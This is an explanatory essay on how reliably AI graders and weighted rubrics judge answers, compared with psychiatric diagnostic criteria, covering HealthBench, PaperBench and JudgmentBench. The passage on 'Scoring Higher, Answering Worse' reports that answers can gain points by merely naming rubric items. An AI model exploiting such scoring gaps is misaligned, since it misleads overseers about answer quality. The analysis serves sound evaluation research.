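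Very inconsistent graders can appear unaffected by wording. One setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its own coherence rating only 63.0% of the time, and rewording lowered that by 0.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude graders from a comparison if they repeat fewer than 90% of their own verdicts on that task.

### Depression ratings and the choice of rater

A psychiatric clinic that uses an AI model to rate interviews has to choose the model, the wording of the request and the format of the answers. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) varied such choices across 11 open models to create 880 raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews on a standard questionnaire of eight depressive symptoms, which the patients had also completed themselves.

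As with Kendell's videotaped interviews, differences in the ratings had to come from the raters. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total symptom scores, while stable differences between patients explained 10.5%.

Much of the variation came from some models giving higher ratings than others. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking patients with depression above those without it. But with the usual cutoff, Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 patients for possible depression and Mistral would flag 80. The patients' own answers would flag 30.

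Two of Lin's changes show the difference between an unclear rule and a mistake in applying a clear one. If an interviewer never asks about appetite, a rater has to decide whether to assume it is normal. Telling the models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the median share of patients flagged by 27 percentage points. The ratings should have changed, because that instruction changed the standard. Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The patients and symptoms stayed the same, but the share flagged moved by a median of 21 points and by as much as 85.

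Some of the disagreement was easy to fix. Lin used 40 patients' own questionnaire results to set a separate cutoff for each rater. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters would disagree about a patient fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which patients were more depressed. A new cutoff can't fix that because it doesn't change how a rater ranks patients.

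Lin tested models with at most 21 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering, so the strongest current models may do much better. Because no clinicians rated the same transcripts, the study cannot show whether people would have been more consistent.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

Even when two graders agree, one of them may have made a mistake. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' and three AI models' judgments of whether answers to medical questions were complete. When a clinician and a model both called an answer incomplete, they pointed to the same omission in 24.6% of cases, gave partly overlapping reasons in 45.2%, and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%.

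The clinician said an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy should have warned about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model instead marked the answer as lacking advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. A developer who revised the answer using the model's reasons could still leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

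Some of these differences arise because "complete" is ambiguous. When a model rejected an answer the clinician had accepted, it was most often because the answer lacked information the clinician considered optional. But when a model accepted an answer the clinician had rejected, it usually didn't mention the missing information. That suggests an error, although a grader might also not mention an omission it considered unimportant.

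For HealthBench, which made up a large part of the comparison, DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' items to model answers and treated the result as the clinicians' judgment. In a second set of 540 answers, clinicians had recorded the omissions themselves. In both sets, GPT-5 Mini, also one of the three graders, decided whether the reasons matched. The 24.6% is therefore rough, and GPT-4.1's errors may have contributed to it.

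The result still suggests that it would be useful for graders to quote the passage behind each verdict, or say what the answer is missing, so that a developer can compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Shared errors and shared readings

Developers sometimes use several AI models as graders and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose three graders each wrongly pass 20% of unsafe answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass 0.8% of unsafe answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, all three will pass 20%. Each grader is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second they always agree.

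Models that learned from much of the same text may well share mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading models from seven families provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula for the number of independent votes among n graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders, the result is two when ρ is about 0.44, so even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of a large panel. Choosing graders from different companies may not help much, since Han and Kim found that models from the same company agreed with one another about as often as models from different companies.

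A panel could outvote many of the errors caused by wording, because models often don't share them. In the tests of safety policies, fewer than a fifth of the cases that changed for either of two models changed for both. A panel would help less with a problem like the one Lin found, where raters agreed with one another more than with the patients' own questionnaires. When each rater flagged the same number of patients, two raters disagreed about 18% of patients, while a rater's judgment differed from the questionnaire for 24%.

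Models can also interpret an ambiguous rule the same way. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The official rules had no instruction for grading an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

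On the three disputed answers, 22 of the models scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the third examiner. Agreement across all 15 answers was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who saw only the models' scores would conclude that the rules were clear. Agreement between models can therefore hide ambiguity in an item as well as error, though three answers are too few to show how common this is.

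### Matching the average human

An AI grader can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another without being more accurate than they are. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people score AI agents' answers to financial questions from one to five. Agreement within the pairs was 0.567 for the quality of the final answer. Agreement between the AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average of each pair was 0.720.

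The two people who scored GPT-5.4's answers gave average scores of 3.2 and 2.4. The second was stricter, which lowered their agreement. A grader that scored near their combined average of 2.8 could match that average better than the two people matched each other. Averaging also cancels some of each person's random mistakes.

A simple model shows how much averaging can contribute. If two people's scores have a correlation of r, and a third grader is just as noisy as they are, that grader's correlation with their average is

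r × √(2 / (1 + r))

With r = 0.567, this is 0.64. About half the gap between 0.567 and 0.720 could therefore appear even if the AI grader were no more reliable than a person. This estimate is rough because Cao and colleagues had only 30 answers and used a different statistic for each figure, neither of which was an ordinary correlation. The AI grader had no such advantage on the other two qualities they tested. For whether the agent's steps followed logically, agreement was 0.979 between people and 0.857 between the grader and the people's average.

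The average is also a poor target when people disagree about what the rule means. If the Thai examiners scored an answer 7, 7 and 1, a grader that scored it 5 would match their average exactly, even though none of them would defend a 5.

### Graders, wordings and answers in one table

A developer can combine these tests in a crossed design, in which every grader judges every answer under every wording. In this invented example, four AI graders judge answers to the woman who missed a warfarin tablet. The item has two wordings with the same meaning, "Tells the user which signs of bleeding need urgent care" and "Does not omit which signs of bleeding need urgent care".

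The first answer tells her to go to the emergency department if she vomits blood. The second does not mention bleeding. The third tells her to call her doctor promptly about unusual bruising, which may or may not count as urgent care. Each grader judges each combination ten times, and the table shows how many times the grader marks the item as met.

| Answer | Wording | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Grader D |
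|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly meets the item | Tells | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Plainly meets the item | Does not omit | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Plainly fails the item | Tells | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Plainly fails the item | Does not omit | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Borderline | Tells | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Borderline | Does not omit | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A and B both judge the two plain answers correctly, and neither is affected by repetition or wording. They disagree only about the borderline answer, which each judges the same way every time. This pattern suggests that the item is ambiguous. The developer should decide whether calling the doctor promptly is enough and write the decision into the item.

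Even on plain answers, C gets about one in ten wrong with the first wording and usually reverses its verdict with the second, negated wording. Both are observer errors. The developer could drop the negated wording, but the errors with the first wording would remain. A one-in-ten error rate would not explain C's even split on the borderline answer, so C may also lack a consistent interpretation of what the item requires.

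Grader D passes every answer, so it looks perfectly reliable under repetition and rewording, and only the plainly failing answer reveals its error. Grader A agrees with D on 67% of verdicts, the same rate as with B. An overseer who saw only these rates could not tell that the disagreement between A and B calls for a clearer item, while the one between A and D calls for replacing D.

The table also depends on someone knowing the right verdicts for the plain answers. If all four graders had passed the answer that never mentions bleeding, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. Experts should therefore settle those verdicts before the graders begin, and leave out any answer they cannot agree on. A real test would also need dozens of answers of each kind, because a grader may judge one plain answer correctly and the next one wrongly.

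## Turning item verdicts into one score

Even if graders made no errors and agreed on every item, someone would still have to combine their verdicts. The fourth premise is that a fixed rule can combine them fairly. In psychiatry the rule is usually a count with a few conditions, and in AI grading it is usually a weighted sum.

### Counting symptoms of depression

The DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient needs at least five, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms (126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1). Of these, 29 include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest (21 + 7 + 1), which leaves 227 ways to meet the rule.

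Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one. The first might have depressed mood, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and disturbed sleep. The second might have loss of interest, a change in appetite, agitation, thoughts of death and disturbed sleep. Even the shared symptom can differ, since one may sleep too little and the other too much. A third patient with depressed mood, guilt, insomnia and thoughts of suicide has only four symptoms and does not qualify for the diagnosis.

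The cutoff strongly affects how many people receive a diagnosis. DSM-5 lets clinicians add "mixed features" to a diagnosis of depression if the patient also has at least three of seven manic symptoms. Studies generally found few such patients, so Zimmerman and Mackin examined the effect of requiring only two (*How Many Criteria Should Be Required to Define the DSM-5 Mixed Features*, 2026). If each manic symptom occurred independently in 20% of depressed patients, for example, 15% would have at least three and 42% at least two.

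### Equally reliable rules with different results

In 1983 the World Psychiatric Association published a compilation of 15 rival definitions of schizophrenia. A year earlier, Jean Endicott and colleagues had applied six sets of criteria to the same 168 patients. All six had essentially the same reliability, but the rate of schizophrenia was up to seven times as high under one set as under another.

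Kappa can also measure how well two rules agree. Suppose that among 100 patients, 28 meet a broad rule for diagnosing schizophrenia and only four of those 28 meet a narrow rule. The rules agree on 76 patients, but they would agree on about 70 by chance, so kappa is only 0.19. Two psychiatrists using the same rule, whether broad or narrow, could still have a kappa of 0.8.

*Reliability and concordance in the subtyping of schizophrenia* reports a similar result for four diagnostic systems. The systems with operational criteria were more reliable, which supports writing criteria down. But the frequency of each subtype varied widely between systems, and the systems agreed poorly on some subtypes.

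Agreement among people who follow a rule therefore cannot show which rule is best. Psychiatrists have to choose on other grounds, such as how patients do later or what the diagnosis is for. A researcher testing a risky drug may want the narrow definition, while a clinic looking for people who need a closer examination may want the broad one.

### How points add up in HealthBench

HealthBench has no cutoff. The score for one answer is

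score = (total points of all items the answer meets) / (total of the positive points)

Items with negative points lower the numerator but don't change the denominator. In the Inspect Evals example about the woman afraid of needles, four desirable items are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, or 22 in all, and inventing clinical information subtracts 8. A reply that meets all four items but also invents information scores 14/22, or 64%, while one that only invents information scores −8/22, or −36%.

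Inspect Evals keeps negative scores for single answers and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. A perfect answer and one scored at −36% therefore average 32%. Raising the negative score to zero before averaging would give 50%.

The larger problem is that points for minor items can make up for missing an essential one. Under this invented rubric for the man with chest tightness, the thorough answer omits only the emergency advice, while the brief answer gives that advice and one reason for it.

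| Item | Points | Thorough answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to seek emergency care now | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that tightness on exertion can come from the heart | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Names warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm | 5 | Met | Met |
| Asks about earlier heart disease and medicines | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Describes how heartburn usually feels | 3 | Met | Not met |
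| Uses plain language | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 30 | 20/30 = 67% | 15/30 = 50% |

Most doctors would presumably prefer the brief answer. The emergency item would have to be worth more than 15 points for that answer to score higher, and more than 20 to outweigh all the other items combined. HealthBench caps each item at 10 points, so a single item can outweigh the rest only when the rest total less than 10.

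*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this weakness in real medical rubrics. The researchers edited an AI model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the score. They compared ordinary addition with a rule that groups related items and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every item in that group.

| Edit to the answer | Change when items are added | Change when items are grouped |
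|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | About +1 point | About +1 point |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

When item scores were added, deleting the key advice lowered the total by no more than the small change caused by rewording, while merely naming something relevant raised it by over 7 points. Grouping the items removed the reward for naming things. It did not increase the penalty for the deletion, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed for another reason, so the deletion could not lower their scores further.

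### Penalties, vetoes and items that depend on others

A developer can change the ranking of the two chest-pain answers without changing any verdict on the original items. In the table below, the penalty is an extra item that subtracts 10 points if an answer leaves out emergency advice. The grouped rule puts the items in three pairs: the emergency advice and the warning signs, the explanation about the heart and the questions about his history, and the two 3-point items.

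| Decision rule | Thorough answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add the points | 67% | 50% |
| Add the points and apply the penalty | 33% | 50% |
| Award points only for complete groups | 50% | 50% |
| Give zero to any answer without emergency advice | 0% | 50% |

With the penalty, including the advice raises an answer's score by 20 points, despite HealthBench's limit of 10. But an answer can still offset a penalty by meeting enough other items. Grouping prevents this within each group, though points from a complete group can still offset a failed one.

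Only the veto guarantees that nothing can make up for missing emergency advice. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, uses this rule. An agent's score is the weighted share of items it meets, or 0 if it fails any mandatory requirement. Psychiatric criteria work similarly when they require a core symptom or rule out a diagnosis because of another condition.

However, a veto magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails a mandatory item 5% of the time, an answer that deserves to pass has a 5% chance of scoring zero with one such item and a 23% chance with five, assuming independent errors. Vetoes are therefore safest for checkable items. In Bank-World, all 25 mandatory items about required actions have automatic checks, and a failed check overrides the grader.

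*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a less strict version for items scored between 0 and 1. An answer gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or if it meets two or more essential items only partly. Otherwise, the extra items count as usual.

Some items make sense only if the answer meets another one. "Tells him what to do while he waits for the ambulance" deserves little credit if the reply never suggests calling one. Likewise, a penalty for omitting a medical warning should apply only if the reply gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for such items instead of removing it entirely. If p is the grader's estimated probability that the answer meets the dependent item, and q is the probability that it meets the item on which the first depends, the credited probability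 is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where λ is the share of credit that remains when the requirement fails. They set λ at 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the item would not apply at all. For the ambulance item, suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. The credited probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.25.

Lv and colleagues compared the methods by training models on the resulting scores. On a HealthBench test, one model scored 56.7 after training with ordinary addition, 54.6 with strict vetoes for failed dependencies and 62.9 with the gradual reduction. The methods ranked in the same order for a second model. Strict vetoes probably did worse because they can turn a small grading error into a complete loss of credit. The gradual reduction still depends on someone identifying the dependencies correctly.

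### Overlapping items and where weights come from

Feighner's group merged poor appetite and weight loss into one item. With separate items, a patient who ate little and lost weight would have been counted as having two symptoms for what may be one problem. Rubrics with many items can also count the same thing more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a less informative answer wins because three items reward the same recommendation. In another, a heading and a friendly closing let an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beat a correct one.

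One remedy is to fix the weight of each category before writing its items. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets made by AI agents, finance experts set each category's weight. Dividing a category into 20 items instead of five makes each item worth less but doesn't increase the category's weight. When all 129 items apply, their weights range from 0.08% for the correct file type to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

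Yang and colleagues instead have an AI model compare every pair of items and say which matters more. An item judged more important should receive α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed ratio. The comparisons form a table of ratios, A, and the weights w are the solution to

A w = λ w

where λ is now the table's largest eigenvalue. If α is 3 and emergency advice matters more than two equally important items, the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. Sometimes the comparisons contradict one another, as when the model ranks emergency advice above warning signs, warning signs above plain language, and plain language above emergency advice. No set of weights fits all three, so the method asks the model to reconsider.

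Across six benchmarks, scoring with these weights picked the better of two answers 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Yang and colleagues caution that an AI model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as medicine.

Equally weighted items may also affect the total unequally. Some graders return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between the scores for met and unmet can differ from item to item. If a grader typically gives 0.9 for met and 0.1 for unmet on one item, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first item raises the total four times as much as meeting the second.

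### PaperBench and its tree of requirements

The choice of weights is harder when an agent's task has hundreds of parts. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. Each paper has its own rubric, structured as a tree. The top level is the whole replication, and the main branches below it are the paper's contributions. The leaves, 8,316 across all the papers, are requirements that a grader can mark as pass or fail.

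The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, so a leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path. Suppose implementing the methods counts for 60% of a replication, one component counts for 25% of the methods, and a leaf counts for half of that component. The leaf is worth 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 7.5%, of the final score.

The tree limits the effect of splitting a requirement into many pieces. In the rubric for one paper, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check whether particular experiments ran. If every leaf counted equally, these would make up 92% of the score. In the tree, their share depends on the weights people gave to the branches above them.

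Research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the original paper's authors. They set the weights by hand, based on how important each part was rather than how hard it was to replicate. An author knows the paper well but may care more about some of its contributions than other researchers would. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

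The leaves also depend on one another. Some check whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results matched the paper. An agent can therefore earn partial credit without reproducing any results. The order of the branches roughly indicates which leaves depend on which, but the rubric does not specify which earlier steps a given result requires.

A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code. With the same kind of agent software, OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, so the scores are not interchangeable. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that later researchers have still used the code-only version because the full evaluation is expensive.

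Since 2025, other benchmarks have extended the approach or avoided the need for such detailed weights:

- *ReplicatorBench* (2026) applies it to the social and behavioral sciences, with 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit across 39 replications.
- *PPT-Eval* (2026) uses rubric trees to grade agents that edit PowerPoint files. AI models drafted the trees, and six experts revised them, with about 150 hours of human work in total. A single PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours.
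- *ReplicationBench* (2025) compares agents' results with those of published astrophysics papers on 111 tasks.
- *NatureBench* (2026) asks agents to solve the same scientific problem as a published paper, by any method, and scores them on whether they match or surpass its best result.

Comparing results with a published number avoids most of the disagreement about how to weight the items, but it works only when the task has such a number. It also gives an overseer less information about where a failed attempt went wrong.

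### Matching a description instead of counting

Some psychiatrists and psychologists have proposed replacing the count. In the psychologist Drew Westen's prototype method, a clinician reads a paragraph describing a typical patient with a disorder and rates how closely the actual patient resembles it, from 1 (little or no match) to 5 (a very good match). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis. The clinician can give more weight to a severe symptom, or to a combination of symptoms, without a formula.

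*A population study comparing screening performance of prototypes for depression and anxiety* shows how to turn a list of criteria into a prose description. The researchers combined the symptoms and durations in DSM-IV into paragraphs of 74 to 104 words about a fictional character, and people rated their own similarity to the character on a seven-point scale. To keep the paragraphs short, the researchers left out the rules for excluding a diagnosis. A longer description could include those rules, but it would start to resemble the original list.

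ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification, takes a middle course by describing the essential features of each disorder and mostly avoiding exact counts, which leaves more to clinical judgment. Depression is an exception. A diagnosis requires at least five of ten symptoms, including at least one of two core ones. By the same calculation as before, patients can meet this rule in 545 ways, and two patients who meet it may have no symptom in common.

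*The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* gives a reliability (kappa) of 0.87 for schizophrenia in the ICD-11 field studies, compared with 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the two clinicians in the ICD-11 reliability studies attended the same interview, unlike those in the DSM-5 trials. As with Chmielewski's recordings, this difference could explain most of the gap. The ICD-11 result still shows that clinicians who hear the same answers can agree closely without a strict count.

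Clinicians may also rely on an overall impression even when they have a list in front of them. A 2024 study, *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion on the diagnosis*, reports that clinicians kept their opinion when they applied the criteria after making a diagnosis. Their first impressions may already have fitted the criteria, or they may have interpreted the criteria to fit their impressions.

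A grader of AI answers could similarly compare each reply with a description of a good one. For the man with chest pain, a sensible grader would probably rank the brief answer above the thorough one without needing a veto. But if another grader disagreed, neither could point to the weight or threshold that caused the difference.

### The case for fixed rules

An overseer can recalculate the thorough answer's 67%, see that the answer missed the emergency item, and argue that the item should be worth more than 10 points. If the developer raises its weight to 25, anyone can rescore old answers and see which rankings change. When a score comes from an overall impression, even the grader may not know how much each consideration counted.

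Fixed statistical rules did as well as clinicians' judgments, or better, in almost all of the nearly 100 comparisons that the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed in a 1989 article in *Science*. In one study, clinicians used the results of a personality test to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, while a formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. A formula always gives the same answer to the same evidence, but people get tired or are swayed by a recent case.

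The exact weights often matter less than people expect. Suppose six items vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. A total using the weights from the chest-pain rubric (10, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3) would correlate at 0.97 with an equally weighted total, so the two would rank most answers in nearly the same order.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found something similar with real rubrics. They kept the items and verdicts fixed and changed only the method of combining them. Compared with a sum weighted by importance, three more elaborate methods changed the accuracy of picking the better of two answers by at most 1.7 percentage points, usually for the worse.

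However, these averages can hide rare answers like the thorough one, which does well on everything except the essential item.

The evidence from 1989 is also limited when applied to rubrics. Researchers could compare the rules and the clinicians with a known diagnosis or a later outcome. But a rubric's weights usually come from someone's opinion about what matters, and few developers can check them against what happened to patients who followed the advice.

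Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a rule sometimes needs an exception. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But they warned that clinicians who are free to override a rule tend to find too many exceptions and lose the rule's advantage. A developer can avoid this by writing a few vetoes into the rubric before grading begins, such as a zero for any reply about chest pain that omits emergency advice, and recording every case where a grader wants to add another.

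## Whether agreement on items tracks the quality overseers want

When two physicians both mark "Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care" as met, their agreement shows that they understand the item the same way, but not that patients who read such answers are safer or that an experienced doctor would prefer those answers. The fifth premise nonetheless treats agreement on the items as evidence that the graders are measuring quality.

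An overseer can test whether agreement on items tracks quality only by comparing the scores with something outside the rubric, such as a patient's later outcome, an expert's overall preference, or a decision to use the work or send it back. These outside measures have flaws too, so a weak match does not always mean the rubric is at fault.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

Reliability concerns whether independent judgments give the same result, and validity concerns whether that result measures the right thing. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of exams and questionnaires, connects them by splitting each score into two parts:

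observed score = true score + random error

The "true score" is the average score an answer would get from a very large number of graders using the same rubric. It may not measure quality, because the rubric itself could be bad. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

Random errors spread the scores out but have no connection with the outcome, so they weaken the correlation:

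correlation of observed score with outcome = √R × correlation of true score with outcome

No correlation can exceed 1, so a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed √R, where R is the score's reliability. If R is 0.49, that correlation can be at most 0.70.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grade and 0.96 for the average of all 17, which shows how much the ceiling can vary. The table also includes two diagnoses from the DSM-5 field trials, since kappa for a yes-or-no diagnosis roughly equals R when the two clinicians are interchangeable.

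| Score | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with any outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician's diagnosis of major depression | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| One professor's grade | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| One clinician's diagnosis of dementia | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Average grade from 17 professors | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Errors in measuring the outcome further lower the highest possible correlation, to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the score has a reliability of 0.49 and the outcome 0.64, the correlation can be at most 0.56.

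High reliability makes a high correlation with safety possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a rubric gives a point to every answer with an even number of words. A program could apply it with a reliability of 1, and the score would have no correlation with safety. Real cases are similar but less extreme. Rhodes's models agreed more under a longer rubric but were often wrong, and equally reliable definitions of schizophrenia produced very different rates of the disorder.

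In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some goal is uncorrelated with the list's scores. No such list can therefore suit every purpose, but a particular list may still suit the purpose its writers had in mind.

### Robins and Guze look for evidence beyond agreement

In 1970, Robins and Guze proposed testing diagnoses with five kinds of evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, rules for separating the disorder from similar ones, follow-up studies, and family studies. If a diagnosis identifies a real illness, the illness should take a similar course in patients who receive the diagnosis and be more common among their relatives.

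Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. Earlier researchers had divided patients into those likely to recover and those likely to stay ill. Patients with a poor prognosis had more relatives with schizophrenia, while those with a good prognosis had more relatives with mood disorders. Robins and Guze concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Even if clinicians had agreed perfectly on which patients met a definition that combined the two groups, their agreement would not have revealed the difference.

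The search for such evidence has since had mixed results. Schizophrenia runs in families and often has a long course. But the evidence from its course is partly circular, because the Feighner criteria required six months of illness and so selected patients who had not recovered quickly. Family and genetic evidence also links conditions that the manual treats as separate. In 2013 an international study estimated a correlation of 0.68 between the effects of common genetic variants on schizophrenia and their effects on bipolar disorder.

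Laboratory evidence has been the most disappointing. The dexamethasone test did not become a dependable marker of endogenous depression, and clinicians still have no laboratory test that can diagnose schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said that the DSM's strength was reliability and its weakness was lack of validity, and that the institute would move its research away from the manual's categories.

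Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler pointed out in 1990 that one definition of a disorder may best predict how patients will do, while another best predicts which relatives will become ill. Researchers cannot choose between the definitions from data alone, because they first have to decide what they want the diagnosis to predict.

A diagnosis can be useful even if the disorder has no sharp natural boundary. Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that psychiatrists had demonstrated such boundaries for few disorders, but that clinicians could use many diagnoses to help predict the course of illness and choose treatments. A rubric might similarly help a developer find dangerous answers even if its total score is a poor measure of overall quality.

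### Attorneys judge legal work in two ways

An outside measure of quality is hard to find in legal work, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created answers with an intended order of quality. They took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor, from a private benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels, with instructions to make the analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, decisiveness and nuance all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions at each level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

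Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. For each task they completed, they either scored one answer from each level with Harvey's rubric or compared the same three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. They never used both methods on the same task. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
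|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favored the higher-level answer (rubric ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations in the top row make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. On average, 17 comparisons covered each pair of levels within a task. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a difference of 13 percentage points into one of 29.

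By the same calculation, it would take about 300 judgments that are each correct 54.2% of the time to match a majority vote of 17 that are each correct 66.9% of the time. Pooling would help the rubric even less if its items favored the wrong answers on some tasks, because adding graders would then make the wrong order more likely on those tasks.

Individual items separated the levels of answer quality poorly. When Yang and colleagues compared an "excellent" answer with an "intermediate" one on a single positive item, the two received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5%.

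Penalties caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. On average, it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower (7.3 versus 7.5). Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers, the same change raised the share only from 57% to 63%, so penalties explain little of their result.

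### Whether the lawyers were judging quality

The intended order of the answers may not match their quality. The researchers based the order on their instructions to Claude, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 test comparisons. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic, but the most experienced lawyers in the main study barely favored the higher levels.

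| Years of experience | Favored the higher level when comparing pairs | Favored it when scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The trend is uncertain because only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of experience and only three had three years or less. But if senior lawyers are the best judges of legal work, the trend is a reason to doubt that the levels captured what those lawyers value.

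Length is a likely alternative explanation, since the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs again. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% of the time after it.

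The researchers interpret the drop with a simple model. Let L be the advantage that comes with being longer and Q the advantage that comes from everything else, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Solving for the two unknowns gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Without the effect of length, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, much closer to the rubric's 54.2%. No lawyer scored the lengthened answers with the rubric, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two methods would remain.

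This does not prove that the lawyers were biased toward length, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answer to be longer may have improved it. The estimate of Q is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

Another objection is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real associate's memo may be precise but shallow, which makes it harder to say which of two memos is better overall. The researchers repeated the test with mixed profiles, but only with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It favored the higher-level answer 58% of the time when comparing answers and 45% when scoring them, about the same gap as before.

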